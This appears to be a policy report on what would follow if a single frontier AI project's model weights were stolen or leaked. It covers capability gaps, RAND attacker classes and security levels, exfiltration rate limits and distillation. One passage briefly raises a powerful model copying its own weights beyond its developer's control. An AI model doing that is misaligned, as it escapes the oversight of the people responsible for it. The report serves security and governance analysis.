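# What would happen if the model weights of a single frontier AI project were stolen or leaked

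## Model weights, a single frontier project, and what counts as theft or leak

Several proposals for governing AI would replace the handful of companies competing at the frontier in 2026 with a single national or international project to develop the most advanced models. The project's most valuable product would be its model weights, the files of learned numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable computers can run the model without its developer. If the project were far ahead of everyone else, a theft or leak could give a rival government, a criminal group or the general public a system well beyond anything they had before.

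### What the weights are and what they cost

Modern AI models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of small processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "weight" for the strength of one connection. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND that has shaped much of the later discussion, uses the word for every parameter a model learns in training. The difference hardly matters for theft, because either way a thief would copy what RAND's researchers described to SecurityWeek as "a very, very long series of numbers".

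Training finds those numbers. In its first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. When the model gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on far less material, at a small fraction of the original cost. It changes how the model behaves, for example by making it better at reading X-rays or making it refuse to help with a weapon. Because safeguards like that refusal often sit in the weights themselves, someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out.

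Inference is the use of the finished model. The computer passes a question through the weights to produce an answer. The weights stay fixed, so a copy works exactly as well as the original.

Training keeps only the final value of each weight, so the size of the file depends on how many weights there are and how precisely the developer stores them, not on how long training took. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives its download size as 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight. At eight bits per weight, the model would take 2.8 terabytes. Either version fits on a drive small enough to carry in a coat pocket.

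Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That probably understates what a thief would get, because the finished weights also reflect what the developer learned from earlier experiments, including the failed ones. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models it never released. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took roughly 12% and 23% of the total. Budgets have grown a great deal since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone,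 according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Still, the weights don't contain the methods and know-how that developers need to train and improve models, usually called algorithmic insights. Someone who steals only the weights can run the model and fine-tune it, but doesn't thereby learn how to train its successor. A later RAND report treats algorithmic insights as a separate thing to protect, with their own five-level security scale and list of 44 ways to attack them.

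### Designs for a single project

A consolidated project is a national or international project that is the only one allowed, or the only one able, to train the most advanced models. The main proposals differ on which of these conditions applies, and the difference matters for theft because it determines how far everyone else falls behind.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the United States took direct control of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. The paper takes no position on whether this should happen. Its many recommendations for making such a project less dangerous include a detailed response plan for theft of the weights. The design doesn't explicitly ban private frontier training, but Hastings-Woodhouse suggests in a footnote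 that the project might have the same effect. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept government contracts, so the project might absorb so much of the available computing power that nobody else could attempt a frontier run. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

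Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Belfield says this would not involve banning private developers. Instead, chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. Once the partnership had moved on to the next generation, the older chips could pass to licensed companies and agencies in member countries. Outside developers could still train models below frontier scale or build on the partnership's models. Belfield expects the partnership to decide on a new generation of chips and models every one to two years, so a company in a member country would trail by about one generation, or roughly one to two years. China would be excluded, and restrictions on its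 chip purchases would continue.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, is the strictest of the three proposals on training outside the project. It models its international project on Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but major decisions, including the release of weights, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

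Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps usually counted to measure a training run's size) without the project's approval. Countries that stayed out but kept to the same limit would count as "in good standing" and receive a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. The gap between the project and everyone else would widen because the limit would hold others back while the project paid for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

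Only the Forethought plan contains a formal prohibition, and it binds only those who accept it. A government willing to forgo the trade can keep training. Whether the project is "two years ahead" therefore depends on which competitor it is compared with. Domestic companies might fall far behind because the law or the chip market stops them. A rival state, which is more likely to steal the weights, falls behind only as far as shortages of chips and talent hold it back.

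*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, instead proposes having no frontier project at all. Its treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the Forethought limit, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The treaty is meant to delay AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until someone knows how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The weights of existing models would still be worth stealing, but no project would be training a new model far ahead of everyone else's.

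### The events that people call a leak

"The weights leaked" can describe at least five different events, and they have little in common beyond the copied file.

A rival state's intelligence service may secretly copy the weights. The state then runs the model in its own data centres, and the project may keep planning around a lead it no longer has. *AI Security Priorities* warns that this kind of theft could erase years of technological advantage.

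Criminals may steal the weights to sell them or to demand a ransom. A seller has some reason to keep the weights scarce, since few people would pay for a file they could download for free. But the buyer could be anyone, and each sale adds a holder who might handle the weights carelessly or resell them.

In the third case, an insider with legitimate access puts the files online out of conviction or resentment. The model is then available much like an open-weight model, whose developer has deliberately published the weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 this way in July 2026, and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that users can download, modify, fine-tune and deploy it themselves. But Moonshot AI chose which model to release and when, whereas an insider may publish a project's most advanced system before anyone has finished testing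 it.

Weights can also leak by accident, such as when an engineer leaves a storage server open or a contractor copies files to the wrong place. The result depends on whether the project's own staff or somebody else notices first.

A fifth event can happen only in a joint project, when a member government keeps a copy of the weights that it has no right to keep. Belfield allows for sending the weights to licensed bodies in member countries, and compares this with sending enriched uranium to power stations, where inspectors have to check that nobody diverts the fuel. The Forethought plan would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders so that the largest member, the United States, could not simply take over. Defences against outside hackers do little here, because the member government already has legitimate access.

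Developers already make such distinctions when they decide whom to guard against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists the groups that one of Anthropic's security standards covers: politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The list omits a state that invents a new method of attack for this one target, which would be the most worrying attacker for a project that held the world's most advanced model.

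In this report, "theft" means that an outsider or insider takes a copy of the weights without permission, whether or not anyone finds out. "Public release" means that anyone can download the weights, no matter who posted them. A thief may publish a stolen copy years later, turning the theft into a public release, or lose the copy to a second thief.

Some related events count as neither theft nor a leak. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another, which copies some of that model's abilities without access to its weights. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, for this purpose. A project with perfectly secure weights could still lose some of its lead through distillation if it let outsiders use the model. Hastings-Woodhouse also raises the possibility that a sufficiently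 powerful model might copy its own weights to computers beyond the developer's control. That would be a failure to control the AI rather than a theft by humans, though some of the same security measures would help prevent it.

### Two questions and an example case

Anyone judging a proposed project must estimate how likely it is to lose control of the weights and how much would change if it did. The likelihood depends on the project's security, how many people and places have access, and how badly others want what it holds. The estimate should also specify the event and the time period. "A 10% chance of a leak" could mean a 10% chance per year that a foreign intelligence service secretly gets a copy, or a 10% chance that the files ever appear on a public website, and a government would prepare for those quite differently.

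The effect of a theft or leak depends mostly on how much better the model is than the best one the new holder could already use, and then on whether the holder has the chips and people to exploit it. A project's weights can be hard to steal even though a theft would change a lot. Consolidation may well lead to this situation, since a single project can pay for better security but its weights are also more valuable.

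No such project exists, so the calculations use a hypothetical one whose model has 3 trillion parameters. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the weights fill 3 terabytes. In one scenario, a single project holds this model and is 24 months ahead of everyone else. In the other, five competing developers hold models of this size, and others match those models' capabilities within 4 months.

These numbers are assumptions chosen to make the reasoning easy to follow, and some have better support than others. The size is realistic, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, though a project with a government's budget might train a much larger model. Five is a fair count of the leading Western companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks the computing power of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, which it describes as five of the world's top frontier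 developers.

The 24-month lead is the least certain figure. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next actor would need a couple of years. By those guesses, 24 months is about right for the two countries' lead over the rest of the world, but about four times the United States' lead over China. A new American project would start with whatever lead American companies already had, so to get 24 months ahead of China it would have to speed up a great deal or hold China back, and probably both.

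## Measuring how far ahead the stolen model would be

A thief gains only the capability they couldn't get some other way. If a criminal group steals a model barely better than one anyone can download, very little changes, however much the stolen model cost to train. The first thing to measure is therefore the capability gap, which is how many months ahead the project's best model is of the best one others can already use.

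A criminal group's best alternative to the stolen model is usually an open-weight model, while the Chinese government can also draw on the best model any Chinese laboratory has, published or not. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Most other measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can test.

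### How a test score becomes a number of months

Researchers run many models on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and combine the results into one score per model. To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on a given day, they take the best open-weight score as of that day and find the date a closed model first matched or exceeded it. The lag is the time between the two dates.

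*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), gives the most recent example. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. Nobody published a better open-weight model in the following month, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release and then drops, so a measurement taken just after a release understates the usual lag.

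The research organisation Epoch AI gets around this by calculating the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and taking the average, which was four months. The average difference in score was 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11). The lag in months depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous, since a model can pass it while probably still being worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. I would use the stricter figure for judging a theft, because a model that is probably worse doesn't give the thief what the stolen one would.

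### The gap in 2026

Many thieves would care more about a model's hacking ability than its general ability, and open-weight models seem to lag somewhat further behind in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the lag using a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on this index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

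*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured hacking more directly. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Its testing of models released between January and September 2025 had found lags of six to ten months.

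AISI's and Epoch AI's figures differ partly because they stop counting at different points. AISI compared release dates, whereas Epoch AI counted up to mid-October, about two months after Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3. If Epoch AI had counted only to the model's introduction in August, it would have found GLM-5.3 about four or five months behind.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, puts GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. It was therefore six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI found the opposite ordering, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the gap is larger overall or in hacking. Together, the 2026 measurements put the best open-weight models roughly three to seven months behind the best public closed ones. The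 five-developer scenario assumes a gap of four months, towards the lower end of that range.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. AISI found that it was in hacking, while Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). One company pulls ahead with a breakthrough, then others work out what it did and copy it. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first of its models that reason at length before answering, and open-weight models took eight and a half months to match it. Claude Opus 4.5 later made AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, reliable enough for everyday work, and an open-weight model passed it on the paper's tests in 4.8 months. A project that made the next such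 breakthrough would start with a larger lead than the average.

### Where the measurements go wrong

All of these figures compare public models, but a thief inside the project's network could take an unreleased one, so the figures may understate the thief's lead. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate about 114 days between the end of training for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with restricted access, and the public release of Claude Fable 5. If a developer had a similar delay today, a thief who took the new model as soon as training ended would be about 207 days ahead of open-weight models instead of 93. The figures could also overstate the lead over a rival state, which may have unreleased models of its own.

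The gap can disappear when it is measured on only one benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known security flaws. GLM-5.3 trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn flaws into working attacks.

Public tests cause a further problem because developers can train their models for them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions. On a private test in which models had to rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61%. A lag that grows sharply on private tasks is a sign that the public scores overstated the weaker model's ability.

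The third error is to treat every month as equally important. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index in November 2026, above the earlier trend. Comparing that score with those of older models gives a rough idea of what gaps of 6, 12 and 24 months would have meant then.

| Gap | A leading model from about that long ago | Its score | Points behind Claude Fable 5.2 |
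|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 159 | 15 |
| 12 months | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 154 | 20 |
| 24 months | o1 (December 2024) | 143 | 31 |

Epoch AI revises its scores as new test results come in, so a difference of a point or two means little. Even so, the most recent six months account for about half of the two-year difference. Progress in a single field can be even more uneven. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend in hacking when it was released, so a hacker would have gained far less by stealing the best model just before that release than just after it.

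For this reason, an estimate of the gap should come with a list of what the project's model can do that the alternatives can't. The 24-month row, for example, covers the period in which usable agents arrived. A thief with that lead would have software that can carry out a long attack on its own, while everyone else would have models that mostly answer questions.

### How a single project could change the gap

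Competition keeps the gap small today partly because each new product shows rivals what is possible and gives them something to copy. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI or Anthropic recently released a new model every 51 days on average. A single project that kept its best model for internal use would give outsiders much less to study. It would also leave fewer developers close enough to the frontier to make the next advance.

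Open releases near the frontier might also stop, depending on who makes them. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, compared with 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. A project that absorbed all American frontier development could end releases like Ergo, but criminals would still have the better Chinese model. They would fall further behind the frontier only if the project sped up or Chinese developers slowed down or stopped publishing.

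The Forethought plan's limit of 10^27 FLOP on outside training would mainly bind companies trying to match the project's largest training runs. It would have allowed DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the limit. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would have banned that run, because its limit is 10^24 FLOP.

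A fixed limit also constrains outsiders less as training gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Better training methods and better chips both lower the cost, so outsiders who stay under the same limit can build more capable models each year.

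A given capability also gets cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. AISI compared the prices of two models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

Outsiders may also narrow the gap through distillation or secret projects. The frontier project's managers might believe they are 24 months ahead because the best visible competitor is that far behind, when a hidden one is only 12 months behind. A theft by the hidden competitor would then change less than they expect, because their lead was already smaller than they thought.

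These forces matter because the measured lag is the time since the frontier passed the level others have now, whereas assessing a theft requires an estimate of how long others would take to match the stolen model on their own. The two are equal only if the followers make the same progress as fast as the leader did. With a 24-month gap, the stolen copy would keep its advantage for 24 months at that speed, 12 months if cheaper methods let the followers go twice as fast, and 48 months if restrictions halved their speed. The range would be 6 to 24 months for a 12-month gap and 3 to 12 months for a 6-month gap.

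A six-month lead is a reasonable scenario for an American project that neither speeds up much nor slows China down. A twelve-month lead fits Belfield's partnership, whose outside developers would trail by about one generation of chips and models. The 24-month scenario requires more favorable conditions, such as effective limits that China also accepts, or a breakthrough that others can't quickly copy.

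### The preparation time a leak would take away

The gap also gives society time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly see that a dangerous capability exists or is coming, and ends when that capability becomes widely available.

Toner starts from the falling cost of any given AI capability. A policy aimed at the frontier, such as limiting how many countries can build the largest computing clusters, can concentrate on a few very expensive systems. But a policy meant to keep a particular ability from terrorists, such as help with engineering smallpox, has to cover more people and cheaper machines every year. Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot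 of land. Toner argues that trying to block access forever would be invasive and ineffective, and would instead use the time before a capability spreads to strengthen defences. Better forecasts can let that work start earlier, and modest restrictions, including keeping new frontier models private for a while, can give it longer to finish.

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide how to use the time. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Developers can act on the first two steps by making a model refuse dangerous requests or restricting who may use it. Society can act on the other three through what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defence and remedy. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance could mean making prosecution more likely to deter attackers,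 defence could mean better security, and remedy could mean having spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

A public release of the project's weights would defeat most of the restrictions on spread, which is one reason Bernardi and colleagues don't want to rely on them alone. The buffer for each capability would end immediately. If the expected buffer was 24 months, a capability the project first reached 20 months before the release would have had 20 months of it, and a capability reached one month before would have had one month.

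If new capabilities arrived at an even rate, defenders would have had an average of 12 months to prepare for those not yet available elsewhere, and would lose another 12 because of the leak. In the five-developer scenario, with its four-month gap, they would have had two months on average and would lose another two. The single project's leak would therefore take away six times as much time, but defenders would also have had six times as much beforehand. They could use that earlier time to prepare only if the project told them what its models could do. If it kept the capabilities secret, as a national project might, most of the preparation would start on the day of the leak.

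The newest capabilities would be the hardest to handle, because defenders get almost no time to prepare for them in either scenario. After a single project's leak, these capabilities would arrive together with up to two years of other advances, and the same security teams would have to deal with all of them. Events in October 2026 suggest that those teams can quickly become overstretched. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush to repair software after a wave of serious flaws came to light, with emergency responders already under strain. Defenders at that time still had one advantage over the open-weight models, because they got access to the best closed models first.

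A secret theft would end the buffer only against the thief, since everyone else would still lack the capability. Defenders, unaware of the theft, would keep planning for a later date even though their most capable opponent already had the capability. Toner also warns that very fast progress could leave too little time even without a theft, and doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

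## Judging how hard the weights are to steal

Security that stops a criminal gang may barely slow a major intelligence agency, so calling a project's weights "secure" means little without naming the attacker. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights therefore sorts possible attackers into five classes by their resources. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

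### Attackers and security levels

The classes are still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies them unchanged to the theft of AI methods.

| Class | Rough size of the operation | Budget | Typical attackers | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
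| 2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals for several months, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| 4 | 100 specialists for a year, with a state's support | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
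| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | SL5 |

The class describes an operation, so the same country can appear in two rows. The leading states can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, but only a handful of class 5 operations. A project 24 months ahead of everyone else would be an obvious target for one of those class 5 operations.

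None of the levels means complete protection. An SL4 system can "likely thwart most" class 4 operations, and RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most class 5 ones. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a theft. If each operation independently had a 2% chance of success, there would be a 33% chance that at least one of 20 operations would succeed.

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary computer security: running unauthorised software, misusing someone's login details, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five cover weaknesses specific to AI systems, access to isolated networks or their signals, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably feasible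 for states but not for the first three classes of attacker, so a company can defend itself well against criminals and still be vulnerable to states.

A project's overall rating is its lowest rating in any category, because strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. If a project has SL4 protection against hackers but SL2 protection against someone entering the building, an intelligence agency will consider entering the building. To work out the overall rating, an assessor would name the attacker, list every place where the weights exist, and check all nine categories in each place. RAND considers five such settings: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and copies that run on another organisation's premises.

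The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. A rating of SL4 or SL5 is therefore much less certain than a rating of SL2, even when an assessor has checked every measure on the list.

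Those measures become far more disruptive at each level. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off employees' laptops. At SL3, two independent layers of security protect the weights, and staff work with them through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 requires four layers and moves the critical protections into hardware, because a state may know of flaws in any software. SL5 requires eight layers, and complete isolation from outside networks for all copies except those serving users. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

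### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts to turn the top level, SL5, into detailed requirements. The preliminary draft, dated March 2026 and published in May, comes from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding they need it. The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

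The design has two nested networks. The outer one, where researchers do most of their work, has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. Researchers can't write code there and try it out as they go, so experiments that don't need the weights run in the outer network.

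The buildings would follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They would be shielded to keep radio signals from escaping, with no wireless devices inside and no windows unless safety codes required them. Two people with the highest of five internal clearances would have to be present at all times, and anyone else would need an escort.

Secure chips are harder to arrange. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or has physical access to the hardware. They report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and that commercial chipmakers don't design against physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a project that waits until it needs them will get them too late.

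The draft also lists unsolved problems. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without a government's help, which would be less of an obstacle for a national project. Encrypted links between distant sites may not withstand the best state attackers, so the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. That may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which would be a problem for an international project that wanted data centres in several member countries.

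### How slowly the weights can leave

One of the draft's safeguards relies on the large size of the weights. Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how fast data can flow out, so copying the model takes a long time even if an attacker controls the software inside and nobody notices.

The time needed to copy the weights out is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. The hypothetical model's 3 terabytes are 24 trillion bits, which would take 40 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second and about 278 days at 1 megabit per second, if the thief had the whole connection without interruption. The 1-megabit figure is only an example, because Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to choose a speed that makes theft take unacceptably long.

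How long the copying needs to take depends on how far the model is ahead of its competitors. In the five-developer scenario, others would match the model after four months, well before the thief had finished copying it. The single project's model would be 24 months ahead when the copying started and still about 15 months ahead when it ended. To make the copying take the full 24 months, the project would need a limit of about 0.38 megabits per second, roughly a sixth of the 2.3 that would be enough for a four-month gap.

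Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits would work very well without hindering legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to it. The harm depends a great deal on how the project uses its model. One megabit per second can carry roughly 40 pages of text every second, which might be enough for a research staff but would be far too little for a service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by sending out only a model's conclusions, not its reasoning. They also designed the network for a developer that uses its best model mainly to automate AI research rather than to sell access. A single project that kept its model for internal use would fit this design much better than today's companies do.

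The limit protects smaller files less. Copying the same model at 4 bits per weight would take 139 days. Copying a version with a tenth as many parameters, which the project might build because it is cheaper to run, would take 28 days at 8 bits. The project therefore has to base the limit on the smallest model it wants to protect.

A limit on the network also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. The draft requires any authorised transfer too large for the connection to travel on encrypted physical media, so the people who handle the media and the keys become targets. It also requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, so a thief inside the project would need to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. Finally, the network limit does not protect copies outside the enclave, such as those a project runs for its customers.

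### Protection and known incidents in late 2026

The task force's target date implies that no frontier developer has SL5 protection today. Their current level of protection is harder to establish because, as RAND notes, they can't responsibly publish much about their defences. Anthropic's security standard corresponds to about SL3 and doesn't cover states that invent a new attack for this one target. Only testing can show whether a company would stop the attacks its published standard says it intends to stop. A national project that took over existing companies' data centres would start from their actual level of protection, whatever its founding documents required.

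As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights, and the main accusations of 2026 are about other ways of obtaining capabilities. But weights have leaked before. RAND cites news reports of leaks at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in 2024, and counts at least one of the two models among the best at the time.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND reports that most intrusions by the groups behind such attacks go undiscovered for years. If an assessor believed there was a 30% chance that some state had already copied a frontier company's weights, and a 20% chance that such a theft would have become public by now, the absence of any report should lower the first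 estimate to about 26%. RAND also lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating claims of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had then shared with only 40 organisations, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. The claims were about people using the model on computers they didn't control, not about anyone obtaining its weights. Anthropic can close a misused account, but it could not switch off a stolen copy. Still, unauthorised use can cause harm while it lasts, and a project that shares its model with 40 organisations has to rely on all of them to guard their accounts.

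### Capability that escapes without the weights

A rival can also narrow the gap by learning how the project builds its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect these algorithmic insights, drawing on the judgements of 20 experts. The 44 routes to stealing insights mostly overlap with the routes to stealing weights, but insights are much harder to contain. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes and can stay on a few guarded servers, while an important idea may fit into a few lines of code or be passed on in casual conversation. It may also exist in documents, in software and in the memories of people who later change jobs.

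The experts worried most about attacks that succeed mainly because of human or organisational failures. They thought even the least capable class of attacker could succeed through former employees, deception of staff, exposed login details or badly configured systems. Expensive hardware around the weights does little to prevent such attacks.

Stolen weights are immediately useful to anyone who can run them, but a stolen insight helps only a developer with enough chips, data and skilled engineers to apply it. That developer can then use it in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the project's 24-month lead included 24 months of progress at that rate, a rival that learned all of its methods could match a given result with about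 an eighth of the computing it would otherwise need. A capable thief may also learn some of these methods from the weights themselves.

Protecting insights as well as weights would change how people work. At the highest security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban remote work on sensitive insights, restrict travel, provide living quarters on site and keep any one person from working in more than one of the most secret areas. A project can choose a lower level for its insights than for its weights, and many would, given these burdens. But it shouldn't then expect good weight security to preserve a lead that comes mostly from its methods.

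Distillation requires no break-in because it uses the outputs a model produces in normal use. RAND includes it among the 38 attack vectors. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News. In April 2026, the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said distillation let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

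The US government made its most detailed accusation in September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say that it significantly shortens the time and lowers the cost of building a frontier model.

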